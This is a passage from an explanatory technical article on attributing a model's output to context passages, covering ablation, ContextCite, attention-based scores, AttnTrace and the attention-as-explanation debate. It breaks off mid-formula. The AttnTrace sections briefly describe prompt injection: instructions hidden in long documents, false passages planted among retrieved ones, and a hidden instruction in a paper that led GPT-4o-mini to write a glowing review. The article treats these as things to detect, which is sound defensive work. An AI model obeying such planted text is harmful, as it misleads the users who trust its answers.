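# Attention-based and gradient-based attribution of generated text to context passages

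## What attribution to context means and how it is measured

Context attribution scores each part of a text supplied to a language model by how much that part influenced a particular piece of the model's output. It matters whenever a model writes from supplied material, such as web pages for a search assistant, filings for a legal tool or manuals for a company's chatbot. This material is called the context, and it usually comes with a question or instruction, called the query. The model can draw on the context or on in-weight knowledge, which is information it learned in training, and a reader who sees only the answer cannot tell which it used.

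Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) formally defined the task in *ContextCite*, and later papers reuse their definition. A source is any unit of the context that receives a score, whether a token (a word or part of a word), a sentence, a passage or a whole document. The target is the generated token, sentence or span being examined. An attribution method takes the model, the query, the target and a context divided into $d$ sources, and returns $d$ scores, one for each source.

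Take an invented case. Someone asks when the Aldmoor footbridge reopened, and the model receives three documents, each with one sentence that bears on the answer:

- s1, from a council notice: "The Aldmoor footbridge reopened on 4 May 2019."
- s2, from a contractor's newsletter: "We handed the repaired footbridge back to the council at the end of April 2019."
- s3, from a walker's blog: "By early June 2019 the footbridge had been open again for a month."

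The model answers, "The footbridge reopened in May 2019." That sentence is the target, and s1, s2 and s3 are the sources.

### Influence and support

All three sentences give a reader some reason to believe the answer. Whether the model used them is a separate question, but the word "attribution" has been used for both. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) traced the confusion to two research communities that used the same word for unrelated techniques, and proposed a name for each.

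Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support a statement, meaning that they give evidence it is true. Worledge and colleagues list three common tests for support: the source contains the statement word for word, the source contains a paraphrase of it, or the statement follows logically from the source. Support is a relation between two texts, so the same sources would support the sentence about the footbridge if a different model had produced it.

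Contributive attribution identifies the effect a source had on what the model generated. Worledge and colleagues give a counterfactual definition for training data, which compares a model with a hypothetical one trained without a given document. In an appendix, they extend this definition to context by asking what the output would have been without the source in the context.

A passage can influence a generated statement without supporting it, or support it without influencing it. If the model misreads a sentence and writes something false, the sentence influenced the statement but doesn't support it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that someone debugging the answer would want to find that sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the opposite case with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A retrieved document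 may say that it is Berlin, but a model that learned this in training may answer without relying on the document. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) describes the result as a gap between the contribution of a passage's text and the contribution of the knowledge it carries. Deleting the text changes nothing, because the weights hold the same knowledge, so the passage scores near zero. A low score can therefore mean either that the passage is irrelevant or that it is relevant but repeats what the model learned in training.

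Measuring attribution also requires deciding what counts as a change in the output. One option is to compare answers. Worledge and colleagues imagine a model that gives the moon's diameter as "3,475 kilometers". Changing the answer to "3,475,000 meters" would not count, because the claim is the same, but changing it to "At least 3,000 kilometers" would, because part of the claim is lost. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) also compares answers. Its experiments withhold one piece of information at a time, sample new answers and compare them with the original. Under this definition, a passage that only reinforces an answer the model would have given anyway has no influence.

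The other option, which ContextCite uses, is to keep the original wording and measure how much its probability falls when part of the context is removed. This gives a graded number and avoids repeated sampling, but the number also reflects changes in phrasing. Removing s3 might make the model slightly more likely to write "It reopened on 4 May 2019", which would lower the probability of the original sentence even though the claim had not changed.

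### Faithfulness and plausibility

Attribution scores can be evaluated for plausibility or faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. The paper's worst-case example is a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it.

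Many datasets include passages that human annotators marked as relevant evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that grading an attribution method by how often it picks these passages measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Annotators cannot see what a model used, so they label what it should have used. In the footbridge case, an annotator might mark all three sentences. Scores of one third each would then look plausible, but they would be unfaithful if the model had relied almost entirely on the council notice.

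Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They call instead for measuring the degree of faithfulness, which may vary by model, task and type of input. Wallat and colleagues use the term differently, calling a citation faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Jacovi and Goldberg don't require support, so an attribution to a passage the model misread can be entirely faithful in their sense.

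### How a transformer produces the next token

The attribution signals that take little compute come from inside the model, so understanding them requires some knowledge of how the model works. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) covers the relevant parts. A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads add information from other positions to the vector at each position, and a feed-forward block then transforms each vector separately.

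An attention head is one of several parallel units in a layer. For the token at position $i$, the head computes a matching score with every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and a function called softmax turns these scores into attention weights. The weights are never negative, and they sum to one:

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}^{(l,h)} = 1$$

where $l$ numbers the layer and $h$ the head. The head then adds together transformed copies of the vectors at those positions, each in proportion to its weight. A weight of 0.3 on some token of s1 means that this token's position supplies 30 per cent of the mixture in that head, at that step. The sum runs over the query and the answer so far as well as the context, so the three source sentences together may receive much less than one.

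After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a longer target $y$, given context $C$ and query $Q$, is the product over its tokens:

$$p(y \mid C, Q) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid C, Q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A forward pass is one run from embeddings to probabilities. When the target already exists, one forward pass gives the probability of every token in it, so scoring a known sentence takes less computation than writing a new one. A backward pass goes through the same computation in reverse to find the gradient, which is how much a small change in each embedding would change a chosen output, such as the target's log-probability.

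### Ablation as the reference measurement

The most direct way to measure influence is ablation, which removes or masks one or more sources, keeps the target fixed and measures how the target's probability changes. ContextCite deletes the source's text, while its successor, described in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), leaves the text in place and blocks every attention head from attending to it.

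Suppose the footbridge answer has probability 0.80 when the model sees all three sentences. Removing one sentence at a time gives these invented figures:

| Source removed | Probability of the target | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | – |
| s1 | 0.20 | 1.386 |
| s2 | 0.78 | 0.025 |
| s3 | 0.75 | 0.065 |

Each drop is the natural logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities. For s1 it is ln(0.80/0.20) = ln 4 = 1.386, so the target is a quarter as likely without the council notice. All three sentences support the answer, but only s1 had much influence on it. A drop can also be negative, because removing a passage that contradicts the answer would make the answer more likely.

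This procedure, leave-one-out attribution, tests each source only while all the others are present. If two documents contained the same sentence about the bridge, removing either one would change little, and the effect would appear only when both were removed. A context with $d$ sources has $2^d$ subsets, far too many to test at realistic lengths, so ContextCite estimates their effects from a small sample.

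### ContextCite step by step

ContextCite fits a surrogate model, a simple model that predicts how ablating parts of the context changes the language model's output. The procedure has five steps.

1. Cut the context into $d$ sources, by default sentences.
2. Draw $n$ random subsets of them. A vector $v$ of zeros and ones records each draw, with 1 for a source that stays and 0 for a source that goes. Each source stays with probability one half, independently of the rest.
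3. For each subset, run the model on the shortened context and compute $f(v)$, the probability of the original response. The model writes nothing new.
4. Apply the logit transform, $g(v) = \ln\frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)}$.
5. Fit a linear function $\hat{g}(v) = b + w_1 v_1 + \dots + w_d v_d$ to the $n$ results, with a penalty on large coefficients, and read the coefficient $w_i$ as the attribution score of source $i$.

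The logit transform maps probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, onto a scale from minus to plus infinity to match the unbounded range of a linear function. The footbridge answer has a logit of 1.386 with all sentences present and −1.386 without s1, a difference of 2.773. The difference is 0.121 for s2 and 0.288 for s3. The sentences rank in the same order as with log-probabilities, but the sizes of the differences change.

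The fit uses LASSO, a form of linear regression that minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \big( g(v_j) - \hat{g}(v_j) \big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term pushes most coefficients to exactly zero. That suits the problem only if most sources really have no effect, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked this on news summaries and on questions about Wikipedia articles. They counted a source as relevant if removing it changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. Few sources passed, even in long contexts. (In the footbridge case s1 would pass, with a factor of four, and s2 and s3 would not.) Sparsity also explains why a few runs suffice: the number of ablations that a good fit needs grows in proportion to the number of relevant sources but only with the logarithm of the total. In one of their examples,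 a question about the weather in Antarctica, the context held 98 sentences and the fit used 32 ablations. Two sentences turned out to matter, and removing both had nearly the same effect as the sum of removing each.

To attribute one sentence of a longer response, ContextCite uses the probability of that sentence, given everything the model wrote before it, instead of the probability of the whole response. The same runs can be reused for every sentence, so attributing more sentences takes almost no extra computation.

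Like ContextCite, LIME, a 2016 method for explaining classifiers, fits a sparse linear model to the effects of ablations, but it gives more weight to inputs that resemble the original. Kernel SHAP, another older method, chooses the weights so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values, a game-theoretic way to divide a result among the players who produced it. ContextCite weights all subsets equally. It found sources whose removal had a larger effect than those found by Kernel SHAP, especially when few ablations were used.

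All these methods assume that sources contribute separately and that their effects add up. Jacovi and Goldberg list this among the assumptions behind heat-map explanations in general, without endorsing it. The assumption can fail, most obviously when several sources repeat the same information. A surrogate model at least lets a user detect the failure by leaving a few ablations out of the fit and checking whether the coefficients predict their results.

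### Top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score

Two measures have become standard for comparing attribution methods, and both take ablation as the truth. The top-k drop removes the $k$ sources that a method $\tau$ scores highest and records the fall in the target's log-probability:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop}(\tau) = \log p(y \mid C, Q) - \log p(y \mid C_{-k}, Q)$$

where $C_{-k}$ is the context without those sources. Imagine two methods applied to the footbridge answer. Method A gives s1, s2 and s3 the scores 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08, and method B gives them 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. For $k = 1$, method A removes the council notice and earns a drop of 1.386. Method B removes the blog post and earns 0.065. With $k = 2$ the measure needs a fresh run with both sources gone, because adding two single drops would assume the very additivity in question. The size of the drop also depends on the question.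 If the model could answer from in-weight knowledge, even a perfect ranking would earn almost nothing, so the measure compares methods fairly only on the same examples.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) looks beyond the top of the list. Park, Georgiev and colleagues introduced it in *TRAK* (2023) for a neighbouring problem, attributing a model's behaviour to its training examples. For each of $m$ random ablations, add up the scores of the sources that remain and treat the sum as a prediction. Then compare the predictions with the measured probabilities:

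$$\text{LDS}(\tau) = \rho\Big( \{ f(v_1), \dots, f(v_m) \},\; \{ \tau \cdot v_1, \dots, \tau \cdot v_m \} \Big)$$

Here $\tau \cdot v$ is the sum of the remaining scores and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. Real evaluations draw random subsets, but this example uses only the three single removals for simplicity. The measured probabilities after removing s1, s2 and s3 are 0.20, 0.78 and 0.75. Method A's remaining scores are 0.10, 0.98 and 0.92, which rank the removals in the same order, so its LDS is 1. Method B's are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.50, so its LDS is −0.5. The LDS depends only on order, so taking logarithms or logits of the probabilities would not change it.

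Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated ContextCite with both measures on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 ablations, it matched or beat every baseline, including leave-one-out. No method can beat leave-one-out on the top-1 drop, because leave-one-out measures that drop directly. ContextCite's advantage elsewhere presumably comes from removing several sources at once. LDS was lower when they used single words as sources, and they suggest this is because a statement depends on more words than sentences and words depend more strongly on one another.

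### Why repeated ablation is expensive

Leave-one-out needs one forward pass per source. In TyDi QA, one of ContextCite's datasets, the Wikipedia articles average 166 sentences and run to as many as 872. Scoring individual tokens instead of sentences requires many more passes. Each pass also gets longer as the context grows. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel calculate in *AttriBoT* (2024) that the total computation rises roughly with the square of the number of sources, so doubling the context roughly quadruples the computation. Reusing stored computation for the unchanged beginning of the text halves the total, but it still grows quadratically.

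In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved that an algorithm can estimate all leave-one-out values to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ using on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ evaluations, regardless of context length. The proof requires the higher-order terms in the model's response to partial removals to shrink fast enough, which appeared consistent with the behavior of the small model they tested, Llama-3.2-1B. They also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can improve on this number of evaluations by more than a constant factor. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the number is about 215, ignoring constants, and each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary forward pass. The method therefore saves computation for contexts of many thousands of tokens, but not for short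 ones.

ContextCite's 32 runs can be done in parallel, but an attribution still takes about 32 times as much compute as the original answer. The fitted coefficients apply only to one context and one response, so the next question needs a new surrogate model and another 32 runs. That is a lot of compute for a service that wants to show attributions beside every answer. Attention weights and gradients might replace those runs. The model already computes attention weights as it generates its answer, and a single backward pass gives a gradient for every context token.

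## Averaged attention weights as an attribution score

The simplest way to turn attention weights into attribution scores is to average them. A model with $L$ layers and $H$ heads in each layer computes $L \times H$ weights for every pair of a target token and an earlier token. Averaged attention takes the weights from the tokens of the target $Y$ to the tokens of a source $s$, averages over layers, heads and target tokens, and adds up the results within the source:

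$$\tau(s) = \frac{1}{L\,H\,|Y|} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{i \in Y} \sum_{j \in s} a_{i,j}^{(l,h)}$$

where $|Y|$ is the number of tokens in the target. The score needs no training and no ablation.

Suppose the model in the footbridge example has only two heads. These invented weights are already averaged over the answer's tokens and summed within each sentence. The rest of each head's weight goes to the query and the answer so far.

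| | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Head B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.085 |
| Measured drop in log-probability | 1.386 | 0.025 | 0.065 |

The average ranks the contractor's newsletter (s2) first, although removing it hardly changes the answer's probability. The LDS is the rank correlation between the summed scores of the remaining sentences and the answer's measured probability across four conditions: all sentences kept, s1 removed, s2 removed and s3 removed. In that order, the scores add up to 0.685, 0.41, 0.36 and 0.60, and the probabilities are 0.80, 0.20, 0.78 and 0.75, which gives an LDS of 0.4. Head A alone would score 1, so averaging obscured a correct ranking that was present in head A's weights.

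Some implementations average over the tokens in the source instead of summing, which replaces a bias towards long sources with a bias towards short ones. Counting words as tokens, s1 has 8 and s2 has 15, so the mean would rank s1 first again, with 0.034 against 0.022. That ranking would be right only because the council's text is shorter than the contractor's.

### A score that works for some models

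Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the summed version as a baseline when they tested ContextCite. It performed almost as well as ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. They used the same datasets and measures (the LDS and the drop after removing the top 1, 3 or 5 sentences) for both models, so the difference lay in the models. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, they found the same weakness in the later Phi-3.5-mini. A user can't tell from the weights alone whether a new model resembles Llama or Phi, and has to run ablations on some examples to find out.

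*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested the version that divides by length on a different task, finding text planted in the context to steer the answer. With Llama-3.1-8B, planted passages made up 72 to 81 per cent of the five highest-scoring passages when instructions were hidden in documents averaging more than 10,000 words, and 75 to 87 per cent when false information was placed among 50 retrieved passages. These are good results for such a crude score, but a passage that determines the answer is probably easier to find than one of several that contribute to it.

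### Heads with other jobs

A plain average weights every head equally, but many heads do something other than retrieve the facts that go into an answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a report of a football game and a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. Phi-3.5-mini's answer included a sentence listing all three of his distances, 27, 21 and 25 yards. The fourth head in layer 19 gave high weights to exactly those numbers in the report. Two other heads, in layers 6 and 25, gave high weights to parts of the report with no apparent connection to the sentence. When they averaged over all heads, a seemingly arbitrary token got the highest score.

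Head B in the footbridge example behaves like those two heads. It might track which organisation the text is about, or follow sentence structure. Its weight of 0.60 on the newsletter may be genuine, but it is irrelevant to why the model wrote "May 2019".

### Attention sinks

An attention head's weights must sum to one, so the head assigns weight even when no token contains relevant information. Much of that weight typically goes to one token, called an attention sink. The sink is usually the first token of the input, and Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that this pattern is useful to the model.

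*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) explains how a token can draw so much weight while adding little. A head computes its matching score from a query vector at the position doing the reading and a key vector at the position it reads from. The paper reports that the first token's key is unusually short but points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which is enough to produce a high score. The token's value vector, which carries the content the head passes on, is also much shorter than those of other tokens, so the head can place most of its weight there and change almost nothing. It is unsettled whether sinks always carry so little information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that read both images and text, cites work that treats the sink as a way for a head to do nothing, and more recent work that finds global information in it.

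A sink at the very start of the prompt usually lies outside the sources, so within a head it reduces all their weights by the same proportion and doesn't change their order. It still affects the average over heads, because its strength varies between heads. In Llama-3-8B, according to *Surgery* (2026), the first head of layer 32 has a strong sink and the first head of layer 1 a weak one. A head with a weak sink has more weight left for the sources, so it counts for more in the average, whether or not it is relevant to the answer.

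Attention sinks inside the sources distort the score more directly. Wang and colleagues observed that the weight within a passage tends to gather on a few tokens, such as full stops. When weights are summed, a passage with more punctuation can score higher for that reason alone. However, they suspect that the model uses these tokens to collect information about the sentence. If so, the weight on a full stop partly reflects the words before it.

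### Weights without the vectors they multiply

Sinks are an extreme case of a more general problem. A head's output at position $i$ is

$$y_i = \sum_j a_{i,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, and $W^V$, $b^V$ and $W^O$ are learned parameters. The weight $a_{i,j}$ is only one of two factors. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed to score each position by the length of the whole product, $\lVert a_{i,j} f(x_j) \rVert$.

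One test compared attention weights with vector lengths in BERT, an early transformer that reads text in both directions, using 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. BERT puts large weights on the special token that separates two paragraphs, but the vectors those weights multiply are short. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for that token and −0.25 for commas and full stops, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. The vectors were also shorter for common words, while the weights were almost unrelated to word frequency.

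In the footbridge example, suppose that all of head B's weight on s2 falls on the full stop, whose vector is a tenth as long as the others. Norm-based weighting then reduces the 0.60 to 0.06, which lowers the average for s2 from 0.325 to 0.055 and puts the three sentences in the right order. If the weight falls on ordinary words instead, the correction changes little and s2 still ranks first. Norm-based weighting can discount a head that contributes little to the output, but not one that contributes something unrelated to the attribution.

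Kobayashi and colleagues also tested a German-to-English translation model. They paired each English word with its highest-scoring German word and compared the pairs with human alignments. Averaged across layers, the error rate was 68.5 per cent with weights and 60.4 per cent with norms. In the best single layer, it was 29.8 per cent with weights and 25.0 per cent with norms. Choosing the layer mattered far more than adding the norms. One reason may be that early layers attended to the German match for the English word just read in, and later layers to the match for the word about to be written. An average over layers combines evidence about these two neighbouring words, which blurs scores for a single token more than scores for a whole sentence.

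A vector's length also doesn't reflect its direction. Two long vectors can cancel when the head adds them, and a long vector may have no effect on the target's probability. The analysis also covers only the attention mechanism, not the feed-forward blocks or anything that happens between layers.

### Mixing across layers and attention rollout

In the first layer, a weight on a position is a weight on the token there. After that, each position holds a mixture of what it has read, and a high weight on the last word of s2 may be a way of reading something that came from s1. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Rollout averages the heads in each layer into one matrix $W_l$, where row $i$ holds the weights from position $i$. Each layer also adds its input to its output (a residual connection),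 so a position keeps much of its earlier content. Rollout represents this with the identity matrix $I$, then multiplies the layers together:

$$A_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad \tilde{A} = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

In a two-layer example, s1, s2 and the target are single positions. In layer 1, s2 gives 0.8 of its attention to s1 and 0.2 to itself, while s1 and the target attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the target gives 0.1 to s1, 0.6 to s2 and 0.3 to itself, so its weight on s2 is six times its weight on s1. With the residual connections included, 0.30 of the target's final vector comes from the s2 position, but 0.4 of the vector at that position after layer 1 came from s1. Rollout therefore gives s1 a score of 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.4 = 0.17 and s2 a score of 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18.

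Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced the input words one at a time with a placeholder, measured the effect on the prediction, and compared the results with attention scores on 2,000 test sentences. The rank correlation for raw weights was 0.69 in the first layer, slightly negative in the third and fourth, and 0.29 in the last. In the last layer, rollout reached 0.71 and a second method, attention flow, reached 0.70. Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the largest flow from each input token. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left it out of its experiments because its computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. The paper also objected that nobody had tested either method on relevance labels independent of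 the model. This objection matters less if the aim is faithfulness rather than plausibility.

The gains were much smaller on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The last-layer correlation, measured there against gradients rather than ablation, rose from 0.09 to 0.13. Rollout still averages the heads within each layer, ignores the sizes of the value vectors, and assumes that a layer's input and its attention contribute equally.

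Abnar and Zuidema warned of a further difficulty with language models that generate text. Positions in such a model cannot read from later ones, so early tokens have more routes to the output, and multiplying the layers together inflates their scores. Abnar and Zuidema recommended correcting for the number of positions each token can read. Cohen-Wang and colleagues included rollout among ContextCite's additional baselines, without mentioning such a correction, and plain averaging did better.

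### Dispersion among passages that say the same thing

Averaged attention is also a weaker attribution score when several passages could each have led to the answer, because the model spreads its attention over them. Suppose four more documents repeat the council notice word for word, with the same matching scores as the original. In head A, the weight on each copy falls from 0.50 to 0.167. The weights on s2 and s3 fall by the same factor, so the ranking within head A doesn't change. Head B hardly attends to the notice, so its weight on s2, the newsletter, falls only from 0.60 to 0.50. After averaging, each copy of the notice scores 0.104 and the newsletter scores 0.258. The two scores were close before the copies were added, but the newsletter's is now more than twice as high.

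Wang and colleagues explain this effect mathematically and call it attention dispersion. Their Proposition 1 concerns one head, the first token of the answer, and $m$ context tokens that can bring about that answer. It gives an upper bound on the largest weight that any of these context tokens can receive, which depends on $m$ and on how much the tokens' key vectors differ. When the keys are identical, the bound is exactly $1/m$, so with ten interchangeable tokens none can receive more than a tenth of the head's attention. As the keys move apart, the bound rises towards one, where it no longer constrains the weights.

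The researchers checked both parts of the argument on questions from HotpotQA. In one example with ten planted documents that all led to the same answer, the keys of the documents' final tokens clustered together. Across the test questions, the average maximum weight fell steadily as the researchers replaced ordinary documents with planted ones, keeping the context the same length.

Leave-one-out ablation would score all five identical notices near zero, whereas attention at least divides the credit among them.

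### How AttnTrace changes the average

AttnTrace makes two changes, one to address noisy weights within a passage and one to address dispersion between passages. To reduce the noise, it averages the weights of only the $K$ tokens in each passage that receive the most attention, with $K = 5$ by default. A long passage with a few heavily attended words therefore no longer scores below a short one just because of its length. It keeps the high weights on full stops, which is consistent with the suspicion that those tokens summarise their sentences.

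For dispersion, it scores random subsets of the context. By default it draws 30 subsets, each with 40 per cent of the passages, and runs the model on each one with the original answer attached. If the context holds ten interchangeable passages, a subset that includes one of them will on average include only three or four of the others, so each keeps a larger share of the attention. The final score of a passage is

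$$\frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}[s \in C_b]\; e_b(s)$$

where $B$ is the number of subsets, $C_b$ is one of them, $e_b(s)$ is the top-$K$ average in that subset, and the indicator is 1 if the subset contains the passage and 0 otherwise. The sum is divided by $B$, not by the number of subsets in which the passage appeared. A passage drawn 15 times will therefore outscore an equally attended one drawn 9 times. More subsets reduce this element of luck, at the price of more runs.

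Wang and colleagues varied each setting in turn and found that values of $K$ between 5 and 10 worked best. In a test with five planted instructions and subsets containing 10 per cent of the passages, $K = 5$ improved precision by 10 per cent and recall by 7 per cent over averaging all the tokens. Accuracy rose with subset size, levelled off, then fell as the subsets approached the full context. This fits the dispersion account, since the full context contains all the competing passages.

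AttnTrace is intended for finding which passage caused a suspicious answer after someone has noticed it. In one demonstration, it found a hidden instruction in a research paper that had led GPT-4o-mini to write a glowing review. Outsiders can't access the attention weights of closed models like GPT-4o-mini, so the researchers fed the paper and the review to Llama-3.1-8B and used its weights instead. This substitution made little difference in their larger tests. On one set of questions, recall of the planted passages was 93 per cent when Llama had written the answers and 92 per cent when GPT-5 had.

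That result is convenient for investigators, but it makes the scores harder to interpret as measures of influence. Llama's weights can't show what happened inside GPT-5, and they probably reflect a match between the planted text and the answer that any competent model would detect. Such a match indicates influence when a passage dictates the output, but it may not when three documents all give a plausible date for a footbridge.

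### Averaging only selected heads

AttnTrace still weights every head equally. *MULTATTNATTRIB* (2026) instead averages a small set of heads chosen in advance, in a model that reads documents containing both text and images. To choose the heads, it runs the model on 90 examples whose supporting evidence is marked, then runs each again with that evidence replaced by material from another document. Heads rank highly if their attention to the evidence falls after the swap, with a penalty for heads that spread their attention evenly.

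About 80 per cent of the model's 1,536 heads scored below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and fewer than 2 per cent scored above 0.6. The useful heads are a small minority, which helps explain why plain averaging failed. The best heads also depend on the material. The top 20 for text and the top 20 for images had 11 heads in common, but the top 4 for each had only one.

*MULTATTNATTRIB* describes its method as training-free. The method doesn't update the model, but it uses 90 labelled examples both to select the heads and to set the thresholds for citing a passage. The paper also calls the selection causal, but the test shows only that a head's attention depends on the evidence being present, not that the answer depends on the head. Because the labels mark evidence that supports an answer, the procedure favours heads that find support. Selecting heads for their influence on the answer requires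 a signal from ablation, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues used to learn a separate coefficient for every head.

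## The dispute over whether attention explains a model's output

Choosing better heads can repair a bad average, but only if attention weights carry information about the output in the first place. In 2019 several groups of researchers tested whether they do and reached conflicting conclusions. Most of them worked with text classifiers far simpler than current language models. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, used a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that goes through a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer gives each word $t$ a weight $\alpha_t$, adds up the weighted hidden states and passes the sum to a classifier:

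$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state, $\theta$ holds the classifier's learned parameters and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. The model has just one set of weights. Researchers often displayed them as a heatmap over the text and treated the highlighted words as the reasons for the prediction.

The statement that attention explains an output can mean at least four things:

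- Importance: the words with the highest weights are the ones whose removal would change the output most.
- Dependence: changing the weights would change the output.
- Uniqueness: no very different set of weights would have given the same output.
- Plausibility: people who see the highlighted words find them a convincing reason for the output.

The papers in the dispute tested different items on this list, and a result on one does not settle the others. Context attribution depends mainly on importance, so a score that predicts the effect of ablation is useful even if other attention weights would have produced the same answer.

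### Agreement with gradients and removal

Jain and Wallace tested whether attention reflects a word's importance by comparing it with leave-one-out and with the gradient of the output with respect to each word, calculated with the attention weights held fixed. They compared the rankings of words using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The tasks included classifying film reviews, news and hospital records, answering questions about short texts, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

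Across the datasets, attention's average correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, and its average correlation with leave-one-out ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. For film reviews from the IMDB dataset, the correlation with gradients was 0.37. Ignoring ties, the two measures therefore ranked a little over two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with the half expected by chance.

Long texts contain many words that hardly matter, and the arbitrary ranking of these words lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this problem but doubted that it explained their result. The same noise affects gradients and leave-one-out, yet their correlation with each other was on average more than 0.2 higher than the correlation of either with attention. The correlation between attention and gradients also rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 when Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simpler encoder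 that processes each word separately.

One possible reason the encoder matters is that an LSTM's hidden state for one word can contain information about every other word, so a weight on that position is not a weight on that word alone. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, added that training a network to classify whole texts does not reward it for preserving each word's identity in that word's hidden state.

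Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the hidden states by importance, regardless of which words those states represent. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and reran the classifier. They trained 24 models on topic classification and on ratings of films, products and businesses. Some models attended to words, others to words and then to sentences.

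In the models with recurrent encoders that attended to sentences, removing the highest-weighted sentence usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90 per cent of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision, probably in part because several sentences supported the same label.

Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention until the decision changed, and compared this with other orders. One alternative ranked items by the gradient of the decision with respect to their attention weights, rather than to word embeddings. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order changed the decision with fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. Attention did better at picking a single item. In 14 of the 24 models, removing attention's first choice changed the decision more often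 than removing the gradient's first choice. Attention's main weakness was therefore identifying sets of items that together determined the decision, which in context attribution would lower the top-k drop more for large $k$ than for $k = 1$.

### What happens when the weights change

Jain and Wallace tested whether a model's output depends on its attention weights by shuffling the weights 100 times, keeping the hidden states fixed, and recording the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste", and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling changed that probability by a median of 0.006. Small changes were common even where one word had a large weight. But shuffling often changed the prediction considerably for hospital records of patients with diabetes, in which a few words almost settle the diagnosis.

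How much a model relies on its attention weights also depends on the task. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019), Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues trained models with all attention weights fixed to be equal. Accuracy at classifying single texts fell by only about half a percentage point on average. On SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy fell from 75.7 to 33.9 per cent. Vashishth and colleagues' explanation was that with a single text, the attention layer works as a gate that lets some words through more strongly than others, which the network can do without, whereas with two texts, the weights on one depend on the other.

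An accuracy of 33.9 per cent is about what guessing among three labels would give. In these models, the second sentence appears to reach the classifier only through the attention weights, so making the weights equal stops it from affecting the output. The drop in accuracy shows that the models depend on attention, but not that the highest weights mark the most important words.

### Adversarial weights

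Jain and Wallace also searched for weights $\tilde{\alpha}$ that differed as much as possible from the original weights $\alpha$ while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. In simplified form, the search was

$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}} \; \text{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}) - \hat{y}(\alpha)| \le \varepsilon$$

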